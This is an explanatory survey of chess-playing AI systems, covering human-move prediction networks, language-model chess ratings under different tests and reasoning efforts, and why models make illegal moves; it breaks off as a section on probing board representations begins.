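No model can predict every human move, because people in the same position choose different moves. GPT-3.5 predicted human moves better than Maia-2, a network built for that purpose, but it may have trained on far more games, possibly including some from the test. It also received the earlier moves of each game, which can reveal a player's plans. Maia-3 receives those too and has only 79 million parameters, but code supplies its board positions, so its lead over Allie is little evidence of how much a model can learn from move text.

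A much larger successor, Allie 2.0, has 5.6 billion parameters and was trained on games up to August 2026. Buffett (2026), in *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*, tested it on games from the following month. On 28,000 blitz positions, Allie 2.0 predicted 57.5% of the moves, a statistical tie with Maia-3 and Buffett's own model, Chessbook-1, which each predicted 57.3%. Across all time controls, Allie 2.0 was about one percentage point ahead in most rating bands, but this test put Maia-3 at a disadvantage because it was trained only on blitz. Buffett has an interest in the comparison, but the results on this measure do not favour Chessbook-1.

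Allie 2.0 is about 70 times the size of Maia-3, so their tie suggests that a larger network adds little to predicting blitz moves. Yiming Zhang and colleagues had already found that doubling the size of the first Allie hardly helped. Stronger players are easier to predict. Allie 2.0 matched 48.5% of blitz moves by players rated below 1000 and 62.7% of blitz moves by players rated above 2600.

Predicting a strong player's moves well is not enough to play as strongly, because one missed tactic can lose a game in which every other move was the one a grandmaster would have played. Several versions of the original Allie and the first Maia networks played a total of 7,483 blitz games against people on Lichess. When Allie sampled moves with its rating set to its opponent's, it performed at 1134 against players rated about 1100, but at only 2136 against players rated about 2500. Setting its rating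 to 2500 and always playing the most probable move raised its performance against the stronger players to 2260.

The researchers closed the gap by adding a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) that averaged 50 simulations per move, with more in positions where the model predicted that a person would think for longer. Against the 2500-rated players, this version performed at 2528, compared with 2318 for a version that used 50 simulations on every move. The search used the model's own policy and its forecasts of the result, both learned from human games, and no engine evaluations.

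## How well do general language models play chess today?

As of November 2026, the best general language models play at about 2000 to 2200 on rating scales anchored to Lichess, roughly the level of a good club player. A year and a half earlier, most of them could not reliably beat an opponent that moved at random. Ratings of the same model can differ by more than 1,000 points because tests differ in the information they give the model, how long it reasons and how they handle illegal moves.

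### Games against a random player

In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had each model play Black in 30 games against a program that plays random legal moves. Each turn starts a new conversation that doesn't include the earlier moves. The model can retrieve the board, retrieve a list of legal moves, or make a move in UCI notation. It loses if it gives three invalid replies in a row or goes through ten exchanges without moving. The game is a draw after 100 moves by each side.

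The games ended very differently for the two kinds of model:

| How the games ended | 15 reasoning models | 29 non-reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Model won by checkmate | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Draw | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Model lost by checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Model lost through invalid replies | 24.4% | 71.9% |

The random player checkmated the non-reasoning models four times as often as they checkmated it. Even these averages overstate how well the models play, because they exclude another 35 models, most of them non-reasoning, that lost every game through invalid replies.

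Non-reasoning models that managed to keep playing usually reached the move limit. A November 2024 version of GPT-4o drew 27 of its 30 games and won one. In contrast, o3 with medium reasoning effort won all 30 of its games, taking about 20 moves per game.

Some of the failures had little to do with chess. When the prompt included the board and the legal moves, so that the model only had to choose a move, o4-mini at low effort went from 73.3% of the available points to 96.7%. Grok 3 Mini gained ten percentage points from the same change. In another experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two copies of a weaker model proposed replies, and a model that was better at following instructions wrote the final reply. This combination scored 78.9%, compared with 41.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, and none of its games ended because of an invalid reply.

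The models also differed in how often they blundered. Kolasani and colleagues call a move a blunder if it lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points, according to Stockfish. GPT-4.1 Mini, a non-reasoning model, blundered on 31.3% of its moves. o4-mini blundered on 11.2% at low reasoning effort and 4.2% at medium.

### o3 against a calibrated engine

Games against an opponent that makes random moves can't show which of two good players is better, so Kolasani and colleagues tested the best models against Dragon 1, an engine with adjustable levels. Level 1 corresponds to a Chess.com rating of about 250, and each further level adds 125. After 197 games across six levels, o3 at low reasoning effort had a rating of 758, the highest in the study, compared with 611 for the average Chess.com player.

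The results at individual levels don't fit a single rating well. o3 scored 81.8% at level 1, which would imply a rating of 511, and 71.9% at level 5, which would imply 913. A player's score should drop much more than this against an opponent rated 500 points higher. The researchers added 35 points to the final estimate because the models always played Black.

Timeouts could explain the pattern. OpenAI's reasoning models often failed to answer within ten minutes, which the study counted as a loss in games against Dragon. These losses don't depend on the opponent's strength, so they would lower the score most at levels where o3 would otherwise have won nearly every game. If timeouts are the reason, o3's moves were better than 758 suggests. Another possible explanation is that Dragon's levels are unevenly spaced.

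### The ratings in November 2026

The leaderboard *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* includes both o3 and the newest models, so it can show progress on one scale. Its prompt gives the position as a FEN line and as a text drawing, along with the moves so far and the model's own earlier reasoning, but does not list the legal moves. After one illegal move the model gets another try, and a second illegal move forfeits the game. There is no time limit per move.

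To connect the ratings to Lichess, the site fixes the ratings of several programs that have played there, including Maia networks and a small engine called Eubos. These are some of the entries from mid-November:

| Model and reasoning effort | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | $0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 | $3.95 |
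| Gemini 3.1 Pro, medium | 2037 | 1923–2152 | 60 | $1.13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, medium | 2025 | 1902–2148 | 36 | $0.10 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | at least $1.58 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | about $2.09 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 1740 | 1471–2008 | 9 | about $0.38 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 | $0.04 |
| o3 | 1334 | 1079–1589 | 27 | $1.63 |

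Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest rating of any language model, but its interval overlaps those of the next five entries, so the table isn't enough to tell which model is best. Newer models are more clearly ahead of older ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro at medium effort is rated 703 points above o3 and would be expected to score 98% against it.

Good play has also become cheaper. Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026, costs less than a tenth as much per game as Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February, and has almost the same rating at medium effort.

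The best non-reasoning model on the list is still gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a text-completion model from 2023. It is rated 1643, more than 1,300 points above Claude Opus 4.1 without reasoning. Nearly all of the improvement since 2023 has come from models that reason before they move.

The site estimates that 2037 on its scale corresponds to a FIDE rating of about 1825, and 2243 to about 2130. These figures come from a survey of people who have both ratings, and nobody has tested whether the relationship holds for language models. The site's operator expects the models to do worse against people, who are better at exploiting a systematic weakness.

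### What reasoning effort buys

Many models let the user choose how much they reason before answering. In LLM Chess, o4-mini became stronger as it used more tokens:

| o4-mini's effort | Tokens per move | Cost per game | Score against random player | Score against Dragon level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 680 | $0.53 | 70.9% | 30.3% |
| Medium | 2,156 | $1.11 | 84.3% | 53.8% |
| High | 5,695 | $2.71 | 96.1% | 61.1% |

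These scores include extra games beyond the standard 30. Another test ran several copies of o4-mini in parallel at low effort to propose replies, which one copy at medium effort then combined. With three copies proposing replies, this setup did slightly better than a single model at medium effort, and with five it did slightly worse. Longer reasoning therefore helped more than adding copies.

The Lichess-anchored leaderboard shows much larger effects for some newer models and almost none for others:

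| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 649 | 1866 | 1755 | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | | 623 | 1963 | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1758 | 2025 | 2124 | |
| GPT-5.5 | 523 | 464 | 378 | 501 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1225 | 1507 | 1587 | 1495 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 457 | 307 | 735 | 1585 |

Gemini 3 Pro gained 1,340 rating points between medium and high reasoning effort, while its cost per game rose from $0.26 to $2.19. GPT-5.5 gained nothing between low and extra high effort, although its cost rose from about $0.50 to more than $4. Some reasoning did help GPT-5.5, since its rating without any was 103.

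Small differences in the table mean little, because most of the ratings have margins of 100 to 250 points. Ratings at the bottom of the scale are also less reliable. The site assigned its random player 400 because Lichess allows nothing lower, whereas Kolasani and colleagues measured theirs at −122 on the Chess.com scale. Both problems are far too small to explain a jump of more than 1,000 points.

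Developers define their own effort settings, so "medium" can mean very different amounts of reasoning in two models. A reasoning model's chess rating is hard to interpret without the effort setting, and the cost or token count is more informative than the setting's name.

### ChessArena and Kaggle

*ChessArena* had 13 models play one another in more than 800 games, about 30 per model. It gave most models the position, the last ten moves and a list of legal moves, without which they could not play effectively. Reasoning models could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer and the others up to 4,096. All models started with a rating of 1500.

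The top-ranked models were o3, Doubao-Seed-1-6-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No model beat the Maia-1100 network, which has a Lichess rating of about 1600, and a few ranked below a random player, mainly because they forfeited games. Nearly all the models played badly in the mode that rejected any answer containing reasoning. Some of the stronger ones still played reasonably well in a "blindfold" mode that gave them only the moves.

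The result against Maia-1100 is out of date. That network has a fixed rating of 1628 on the Lichess-anchored leaderboard, where ten reasoning models now have ratings above 1800. Only two of the ten, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, were released as early as 2025.

Kaggle, a data science platform owned by Google, began its own chess contest with an exhibition in August 2025. Eight models from six companies and laboratories took part. Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament* describes a knockout with up to four games per match, and *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* adds that test matches determined the seeding. o3 beat Grok 4 in the final.

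McShane (2025), in *LLM chess*, called the standard of play "woeful", though he noted that most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves. In a game from the final, o3 advanced a pawn that had been shielding its queen from Black's bishop. It failed to move the queen, and Grok 4 captured it. Four moves later, Grok 4 took a pawn with its queen and lost the queen to a knight that attacked it and the king together. McShane attributes the game's sensible opening to the many published games in the training data.

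Kaggle ranked the eight models by games between every pair, because a knockout shows little about their relative strength. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* announced more than a hundred matches per pair, while Chessdom reports that the first ranking used at least 40. The models received only text, with no tools and no check on whether a move was legal.

*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the top two chess ratings in Kaggle's Game Arena by February 2026. These ratings come from games between language models, so they rank the models but can't be converted into human or engine ratings. Google runs the contest and makes both models, but the Lichess-anchored leaderboard supports the result. Gemini 3 Pro is rated 1963 there, compared with 1072 for GPT-5.2 and 1010 for Claude Opus 4.5, all at high effort.

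### Thirty-two games against engines

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* tested three general models at high reasoning effort in October 2026. Each model played four games against each of eight engines, playing two fixed openings once as White and once as Black. The engines' ratings ranged from 1978 to 2865 on a scale that the researchers anchored to Lichess using the known strength of Leela networks.

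| Model | Rating | Ordinary positions without a mistake | Tactical puzzles without a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 89.0% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 86.8% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 73.6% | 53.5% |

The last two columns come from separate tests of 1,000 positions each. They give the share of positions in which the model's move lowered the expected score by less than 10 percentage points, according to Stockfish's evaluation. A player with a rate of 89% would make four or five mistakes in a 40-move game.

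The paper gives a Lichess blitz rating of 2470 for the median FIDE master, two titles below grandmaster, and 2730 for the median grandmaster. Gemini 3.1 Pro would be expected to score about 18% against a player rated 2470. The paper's model, Queen, which connects a small language model to a Leela network, reached 2697.

The ratings are rough because each is based on only 32 games. Under the Elo formula, 2201 corresponds to about 10 points out of 32 against these opponents, 2071 to 7½, and 1822 to 3. Kolasani and colleagues' method would give margins of error of about 175 rating points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol and 220 for GPT-5.6 Luna, so Gemini's lead over Sol could be chance. More games would have been expensive, since Sol often cost more than $15 per game.

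The Lichess-anchored leaderboard gives Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly the same rating, 2178, but its ratings for the other two models are not close. At high effort, it rates Sol at 1587 and Luna at 735. Luna's two ratings differ by 1,087 points, far more than either margin of error. The leaderboard's pool includes many weak players, and forfeiting against one of them lowers a model's rating a lot. All eight engines in the October test were strong, so a model that forfeited there would often have lost anyway. This may partly explain the differences, but the prompts, openings and calibration also differed.

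The same generation of models can look much weaker on a stricter test. Epoch AI (2025) used FEN notation to give models positions in which Stockfish finds a single best move. It counted any other move as wrong, even a good second-best move that might do no harm in a game. In December 2025 the best model solved less than 40% of the positions.

### Why Gemini 3.1 Pro also has a rating of 1149

In July 2026 the site chessbench.ai rated a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1149, the highest of any model there. *ChessBench* (2026), an essay signed "Claude.ai", reports this rating and concludes that the best language model plays like a novice. The October test rated the same preview line 1,052 points higher. If the two scales were the same, a gap that large would give the higher-rated player an expected score of 99.8% against the lower-rated one.

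The essay does not specify the site's opponents, its reasoning effort, or the anchor for its scale, so it is impossible to say exactly how much each contributes to the gap. But other evidence shows how large each effect could be.

Forfeits are the easiest to estimate. The site calculates a "coherence" score by multiplying the share of legal moves by the share of games with no illegal moves. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.810, so at most 19% of its games contained an illegal move. This is consistent with its results on the Lichess-anchored leaderboard, where 99.5% of its moves at medium effort were legal at the first attempt. If errors are independent, a player with that rate would play 40 moves without an illegal one in about 82% of games (0.995⁴⁰). Its coherence score would then be 0.995 × 0.82, or about 0.81.

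The model therefore probably followed the rules equally well on both sites, but the penalty for illegal moves may have differed. A player with the model's rate of illegal moves forfeits about 18% of its games if the first illegal move loses, but only about 2% under the leaderboard's rule, where the second illegal move loses.

How much forfeits lower the model's rating depends on its opponents. Suppose the model forfeits 19% of its games and scores 50% overall. It then scores 0.50/0.81, or 62%, in the games it completes, which would raise its rating by only 83 points. The same forfeits lower the rating far more against weak opponents. A player of 2201 strength would win almost every completed game against opponents rated 900 but score only 81% overall, which gives an Elo rating of about 1150. Forfeits could thus explain less than a tenth of the gap or nearly all of it.

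Reasoning effort alone could also be enough. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings at medium and high effort differ by only 141 points, but the leaderboard has no rating for it at low effort. Its predecessor's rating fell 1,340 points from high effort to medium, and Gemini 3 Flash's fell more than 1,200 from medium to low.

A difference in the scale's starting point can't account for everything, because it would shift all models by the same amount:

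| Model | chessbench.ai | Lichess-anchored leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1149 | 2037 (medium), 2178 (high) |
| GPT-5.5 | 1119 | 378 to 523 (low to extra high) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1100 | 1889 (medium) |
| GPT-5.4 | 1029 | 1148 (high) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1015 | 2018 (medium) |

Chessbench.ai rates Gemini 3.1 Pro about 900 points lower than the leaderboard does, and GPT-5.5 about 600 points higher. Its ratings for all five models fall within a range of 134 points. Frequent forfeits would compress the ratings this way, as would starting every model at the same rating and playing few games.

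*ChessBench* attributes the low ratings to illegal moves, but its figures don't support this as the whole explanation. GPT-5.4 had the highest coherence, 0.915, but was rated 120 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest score for move accuracy.

The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists another rating, 1874 for the Gemini 3.1 Pro preview in April, on a leaderboard for reasoning models. The 1149 rating is valid for one site's rules and opponents, but without a known anchor it is not evidence that the model plays like a person rated 1149. The two Lichess-anchored tests, which agree to within 25 points, are better evidence of the model's strength when it has time to reason.

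### The distance to Stockfish

Subtracting Gemini 3.1 Pro's 2201 from Stockfish's CCRL rating would give a meaningless number, because the two ratings come from different pools.

The October test does include weakened versions of Stockfish on the same scale as the language models:

| Stockfish's search limit per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| 10 nodes | 1978 |
| 100 nodes | 2085 |
| 1,000 nodes | 2597 |
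| 3,000 nodes | 2838 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro plays at a level between Stockfish limited to 100 nodes and Stockfish limited to 1,000. At its top speed, the full engine searches 1,000 nodes in about two millionths of a second.

Gemini 3.1 Pro would be expected to score about 2.5% against the 3,000-node version. Its gap to full-strength Stockfish is therefore more than 637 points on this scale, give or take the margin of error. The test did not include a version stronger than the 3,000-node one, so it is unknown how much larger the gap is.

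A match against Stockfish at full strength probably wouldn't show how far behind the language models are, because no finite rating difference fits best when one side loses every game. For this reason, the *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, which continues the tests by Kolasani and colleagues, gives no rating to models that win or lose every game. Measuring the gap would require a series of opponents of increasing strength between the language models and Stockfish, each close enough to the next to take points from it.

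## Why do language models make illegal moves?

A language model can fail to give a legal move because it gets a piece's position wrong, misapplies a rule, writes a legal move incorrectly or ignores the requested format. Many tests count all of these as illegal moves. Reasoning reduces the first two kinds of error a lot, but some reasoning models often fail to give a readable answer.

### Four kinds of error

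A model that receives a FEN line has to count squares to find the pieces. In *ChessQA*, Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025) asked GPT-5 about a position where the row from a6 to h6 reads `p2bp1Np`. The digits give the number of empty squares, so the white knight is on g6. GPT-5 placed it on f6. A knight on g6 can't reach any of the squares that a knight on f6 can, so any move planned for a knight on f6 would have been illegal.

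A model may also know where the pieces stand and misapply a rule. Each of these illegal moves looks normal for the piece that makes it:

| Rule | Moves so far | Illegal next move | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin | 1. d4 Nf6 2. c4 e6 3. Nc3 Bb4 | 4. Nb5 | The knight shields White's king from the bishop on b4 |
| Check | 1. e4 d6 2. Bb5+ | 2... Nf6 | Black's king would still be in check |
| Castling | 1. e4 b6 2. g3 Ba6 3. Bg2 e6 4. Nf3 Nf6 | 5. O-O | The king would cross f1, which the bishop on a6 attacks |
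| En passant | 1. e4 e6 2. e5 d5 3. Nf3 Nc6 | 4. exd6 | White could capture the pawn this way only on move 3 |

*ChessArena* gave models a position in FEN notation and a square, and asked which piece stood there and where it could legally move. GPT-4.1 named the right piece 98.0% of the time, but only about 89% of the moves it listed were legal. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, named the right piece only 36.0% of the time, so it often misread the board before it had to apply any rule.

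Notation errors can cause a good move to be rejected or misread. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) shows the position after 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 in several notations. If a model playing Black answers "Nc6" to move its knight to c6, a program that accepts only UCI will reject the move. If it writes "c6" instead, a program that reads SAN will accept the answer but move a pawn.

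Format errors happen when the program can't find a move in the answer at all. A model might write "I would play b8c6" when the prompt asked for the move alone between two markers. ChessArena counted these failures separately from illegal moves, and let a model retry up to five times before it forfeited. These are shares of all attempts during games:

| Model | Given a list of legal moves | Unreadable | Illegal | Legal |
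|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | no | 51.1% | 1.6% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 38.5% | 9.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 31.8% | 0.5% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 9.8% | 18.4% | 71.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | 5.0% | 1.6% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 1.4% | 40.8% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | yes | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99.0% |

o3 hardly ever proposed an illegal move, but more than half of its answers were unreadable. Some may have reached the limit of 16,384 tokens before giving a move. DeepSeek-V3, which did not reason at length, had the opposite problem. A list of legal moves nearly eliminated illegal moves but did much less for Gemini 2.5 Pro's unreadable answers. Forfeits ended 31.1% of all games, more than checkmate did.

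### Rebuilding the board from moves

*Causal Masking on Spatial Data* points out that a legal sequence of moves leads to exactly one position. A model that receives only the moves therefore has enough information to work out the position, but it has to replay the game to do so.

*ChessGPT* (2023) includes a small test of whether a model can complete a move legally, like the one Toshniwal and colleagues gave their game-record model. In one example, the model reads the game 1. e4 e6 2. d4 d5 3. e5 c5 4. c3 Nc6 5. Nf3 Nge7 6. a3 a5 7. Bd3 Bd7 8. Be3 in UCI notation, followed by the starting square d8, and has to give the destination square. Black's queen is on d8, and the correct answers are b8, b6, c7 and c8. The queen can reach b8 only because a knight and a bishop have left the back row, and it can't go to a5 because Black's own pawn is there.

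A harder test is to reconstruct the whole board. In one ChessGPT example, the model must convert a 36-move game into a FEN line. Aidan Cooper's PGN2FEN test (2025) uses the same task and requires an exact match. Wen and colleagues report that the test exposed failures to reconstruct the board over long games.

ChessQA includes an easier version of this task, in which the model starts from a FEN line and works out the position after 1 to 15 half-moves. These questions make up 300 of the 1,100 in its section on basic rules, where GPT-5 with reasoning scored 97%. Even if all its errors were in those 300 questions, it would have rebuilt the board correctly in more than 85% of them.

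Models did far worse when they had to rebuild the board from an entire game, given as a conversation with one move per message. On 100 such positions from ChessArena, DeepSeek-R1 got 5% right and Doubao-Seed-1-6-Thinking got 1%. Many of their answers had the wrong move number. These were different models from GPT-5, so game length may not explain the whole difference, but it clearly affected these models. When DeepSeek-R1 had to choose a move from the conversation alone, its legal answers came after 72 turns on average and its illegal ones after 112.

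For GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering, both averages were 94. ChessArena attributes this to a shortcut in which GPT-4.1 often just moved the same piece again. In one game, its last move was f1h3, and it then answered h3e6. This shortcut usually gets the starting square right without any knowledge of the rest of the board.

### Supplying the board or the legal moves

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes that a FEN line gives the position directly, whereas a reader of PGN has to replay the moves. The model still has to decode the FEN line.

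A board diagram is easier to decode because every square has its own symbol. The row `5N2` becomes `. . . . . N . .`, so the model doesn't have to expand digits into empty squares. A diagram alone leaves out castling rights and en passant. The Lichess-anchored leaderboard described earlier gives every model both a diagram and a FEN line, so we can't tell from its results how much the diagram helps.

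Wen and colleagues also tested giving the models a list of every piece and its square. The list raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's score on all of ChessQA from 14.5% to 23.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 24.1% to 31.0%. One of the 50 tasks asks for exactly this list, but that task can account for less than 3 percentage points of either gain, so most of the improvement came from other questions, where the models had apparently been misreading the board.

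ChessArena compared four kinds of input on the same 1,000 positions. This table shows how often each model's answer was a legal move:

| Model | Moves only | FEN | Moves and legal-move list | FEN and legal-move list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 86.9% | 98.0% | 98.4% | 99.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-1-6-Thinking | 43.6% | 90.7% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.7% | 85.5% | 98.7% | 99.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.6% | 82.5% | 94.7% | 100.0% |
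| GPT-4.1 | 72.7% | 71.6% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 68.4% | 98.2% | 99.6% |

The first four are reasoning models, and a FEN line helped all of them. It did not help GPT-4.1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, perhaps because continuing a sequence of moves is more like what they did in training than decoding a board is. In a separate test, adding the game's moves in PGN to the FEN line raised GPT-4.1's share of legal moves from 68.4% to 75.4%.

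Every model made fewer illegal moves with the list, but a list can also make models analyse less. ChessArena's puzzle results suggest how much this can lower accuracy. GPT-4.1 solved 15.9% of the puzzles without the list and 7.2% with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 19.9% to 14.0%, and o3 from 58.6% to 55.6%, though DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao-Seed-1-6-Thinking did slightly better with the list.

A model can analyze a position at length and still misread the board. In ChessArena's main example, Black has just captured a pawn on d4, and White would normally take back with the knight. Qwen3, which was not given a list of legal moves, analyzed this capture but cited the risk of Black's queen taking the knight. That reply is illegal because Black's own pawn on d6 blocks the queen. Qwen3 chose a legal bishop move instead, so a count of illegal moves would miss the error.

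### Familiar, altered and random positions

In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker tested whether models break the rules more often in unfamiliar positions. They used three groups of 500:

- Familiar positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of 2.7 million games by strong players.
- Altered positions came from ten random legal moves by each side, and none was in the database.
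- Random positions had both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. The researchers discarded impossible arrangements.

Each model received a FEN line and had to give its move in both SAN and UCI. Stockfish measured how many centipawns the move lost, up to a cap of 1,000. Every illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000.

Each cell shows the average loss, followed by the share of illegal moves:

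| Model and reasoning | Familiar | Altered | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 648, 62.8% | 893, 82.4% | 989, 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 175, 14.4% | 514, 28.0% | 849, 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal | 56, 3.0% | 441, 21.0% | 838, 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate | 9, 0.0% | 70, 0.0% | 287, 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | 14, 0.2% | 207, 8.2% | 729, 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, none | 35, 2.2% | 434, 17.0% | 830, 72.0% |

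The GPT figures are for UCI answers and the others are for SAN answers. Small differences between the companies' models therefore mean little, because notation alone changed the rate of illegal moves by several percentage points. Over all 1,500 positions, GPT-5 at minimal effort gave illegal moves in 33.8% of its SAN answers and 29.7% of its UCI answers. GPT-3.5 did worse in UCI, with 80.3% illegal moves compared with 74.7% in SAN.

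Leela, with two seconds per position, lost between 4 and 54 centipawns on average, depending on the group. It made no illegal moves because its code filters them out. A player choosing legal moves at random had a lower average loss than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in every group, and a lower average loss than GPT-5 at minimal effort in every group except familiar positions.

In one random position, White was in check and had a pawn on b7, one step from promotion. GPT-3.5 promoted the pawn and GPT-5 at minimal effort captured something with a knight, but both moves left White in check. GPT-4o answered "b7g7+", which would move the pawn sideways like a rook. GPT-5 at moderate effort found a legal way out of check, the same move the random player chose, but it lost 992 centipawns.

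### Is this a failure to generalise?

Pleiss and colleagues argue that the models have not learned rules they can apply in any position. The rules are always the same, so a player who knows them might need more time in an unfamiliar position but should not break them more often. The researchers consider the illegal moves better evidence for their argument than the centipawn losses, because good moves may be harder to find in unfamiliar positions.

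The losses also depend heavily on how the researchers scored illegal moves. For GPT-5 at minimal effort, penalties for illegal moves account for 650 of the 838 centipawns lost per random position. But the trend doesn't depend on the penalties, because the average loss among legal moves also rose, from 26 centipawns in familiar positions to 292 in altered ones and 537 in random ones, where the legal moves were no better than random play.

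Check is a more serious complication, because the side to move was in check in 54% of the random positions, compared with 3.4% of the altered and 0.4% of the familiar ones. A player in check usually has only a few legal moves, so a move that follows the rules for how the piece moves will probably still be illegal. Positions with a check account for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves in the random group, depending on the model. Only two familiar positions involved a check, so the experiment can't show whether the models handle check better in familiar positions.

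Check does not explain the whole increase. In positions without check, GPT-4o's share of illegal moves still rose from 32.7% in the altered group to 51.7% in the random group, and the other models' shares rose too.

The experiment also can't show whether models misread the board or misapply the rules. Models divide text into tokens according to how often strings occur, so they may split the FEN line of an unusual position into less familiar tokens. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge this but did not try another way of presenting the board. They also had no human results for the same positions.

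Claude's result includes many format errors. The prompt asked for structured output only, but Claude often began reasoning in plain text, and 200 of its 500 answers on random positions were cut off at the limit of 1,024 tokens. Without those answers, its share of illegal moves was 54.3% instead of 72.0%. The positions where answers were cut off may have been harder than the rest, so the lower figure isn't an estimate of how Claude would do with a higher limit.

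### What more reasoning changed

All the models except GPT-5 at moderate effort ran with as little reasoning as their settings allowed. Moderate effort eliminated GPT-5's illegal moves in familiar and altered positions and cut its illegal-move rate in random ones from 65.0% to 12.4%. Nearly all of the remaining illegal moves came in positions with a check, where 21.9% of its answers were illegal, compared with 0.9% in positions without one.

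At moderate reasoning effort, GPT-5 can usually apply the rules to unfamiliar boards, though it has a persistent weakness when its king is in check. It needed about 17,000 tokens per random position, compared with 3,400 per familiar one.

Pleiss and colleagues take a less favourable view of reasoning, suggesting that it mainly helps models use what they have memorised. GPT-5's average loss was about 16 times as high in random positions as in familiar ones at minimal effort, and 25 times as high at moderate effort. But the ratio grew because the loss in familiar positions became very small. In the figures above, the difference between the two groups shrank from 782 centipawns to 278. The largest proportional improvement, 85%, was in the altered positions, which were not in the database.

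GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and the newest model in the experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often Gemini 4 or GPT-6 Astra would make illegal moves, especially with more reasoning.

### A smaller transformer that mostly follows the rules

*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) reports a much better result from a model trained only on chess. The 270-million-parameter transformer learned from Ruoss and colleagues' data to predict Stockfish's best move given a FEN line, and no code filtered its moves.

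The researchers first removed about 2.5 million of the 528 million training positions. These had pieces that a player can get only by promoting a pawn, such as a third queen or a second bishop on squares of the same colour. They then tested the model on such positions and on stranger ones:

| Test positions | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| Ordinary positions and puzzles | 100% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or two bishops on one colour | 99.6% |
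| Other positions with extra pieces | 97.2% |
| Other positions with two bishops on one colour | 97.6% |
| Fischer random starting positions | 96.5% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% |
| Boards with 3 to 15 white knights and 2 to 4 white rooks | 90.2% |

All four illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles involved pinned pieces. In one, Black's queen on d5 shielded its king from White's queen on b3. The model played d5g2, which would have been checkmate if the queen had been free to move. A piece was pinned in 342 puzzles, so the model handled most of them correctly.

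It also played Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and 96% of its moves were legal. But it was not a strong player. Its Lichess bullet rating was about 1550, and on the boards full of knights it matched Stockfish's first choice only 2% of the time.

A transformer can therefore learn rules that mostly hold in kinds of position missing from its training data. A general language model may not have learned them as well, since it is trained on far less chess and on many other kinds of text. The tests also differ in difficulty. On the boards full of knights, White is to move and Black has only a king, so White can't be in check or have a pinned piece. This test therefore leaves out the situation in which language models, given random positions, made most of their illegal moves.

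## What does each system represent about the board?

Stockfish and Leela are given the location of every piece, so the question is which other concepts their networks form, such as threats and pins. A model that reads game records has to use the moves to work out where the pieces are. Researchers have found a nearly complete representation of the board in the activations of small models of this kind, and representations of many familiar chess concepts in AlphaZero's. Establishing whether a network uses this information to choose a move is harder. For general language models, most of the evidence comes from their answers.

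After 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3, Stockfish's network receives the knight's square and, since version 18, an input for the knight's attack on the e5 pawn. Leela's network also receives the knight's square but has to compute the attack. A game-record model receives only the text of the moves, so it also has to infer that the knight came from g1 and that g1 is now empty. A general language model has to do the same unless the prompt also describes the board.

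### Probes and interventions

As a network processes its input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read one fact from those numbers, while the network itself stays unchanged. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, used a separate probe for each square and layer:

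P = softmax(A · W)

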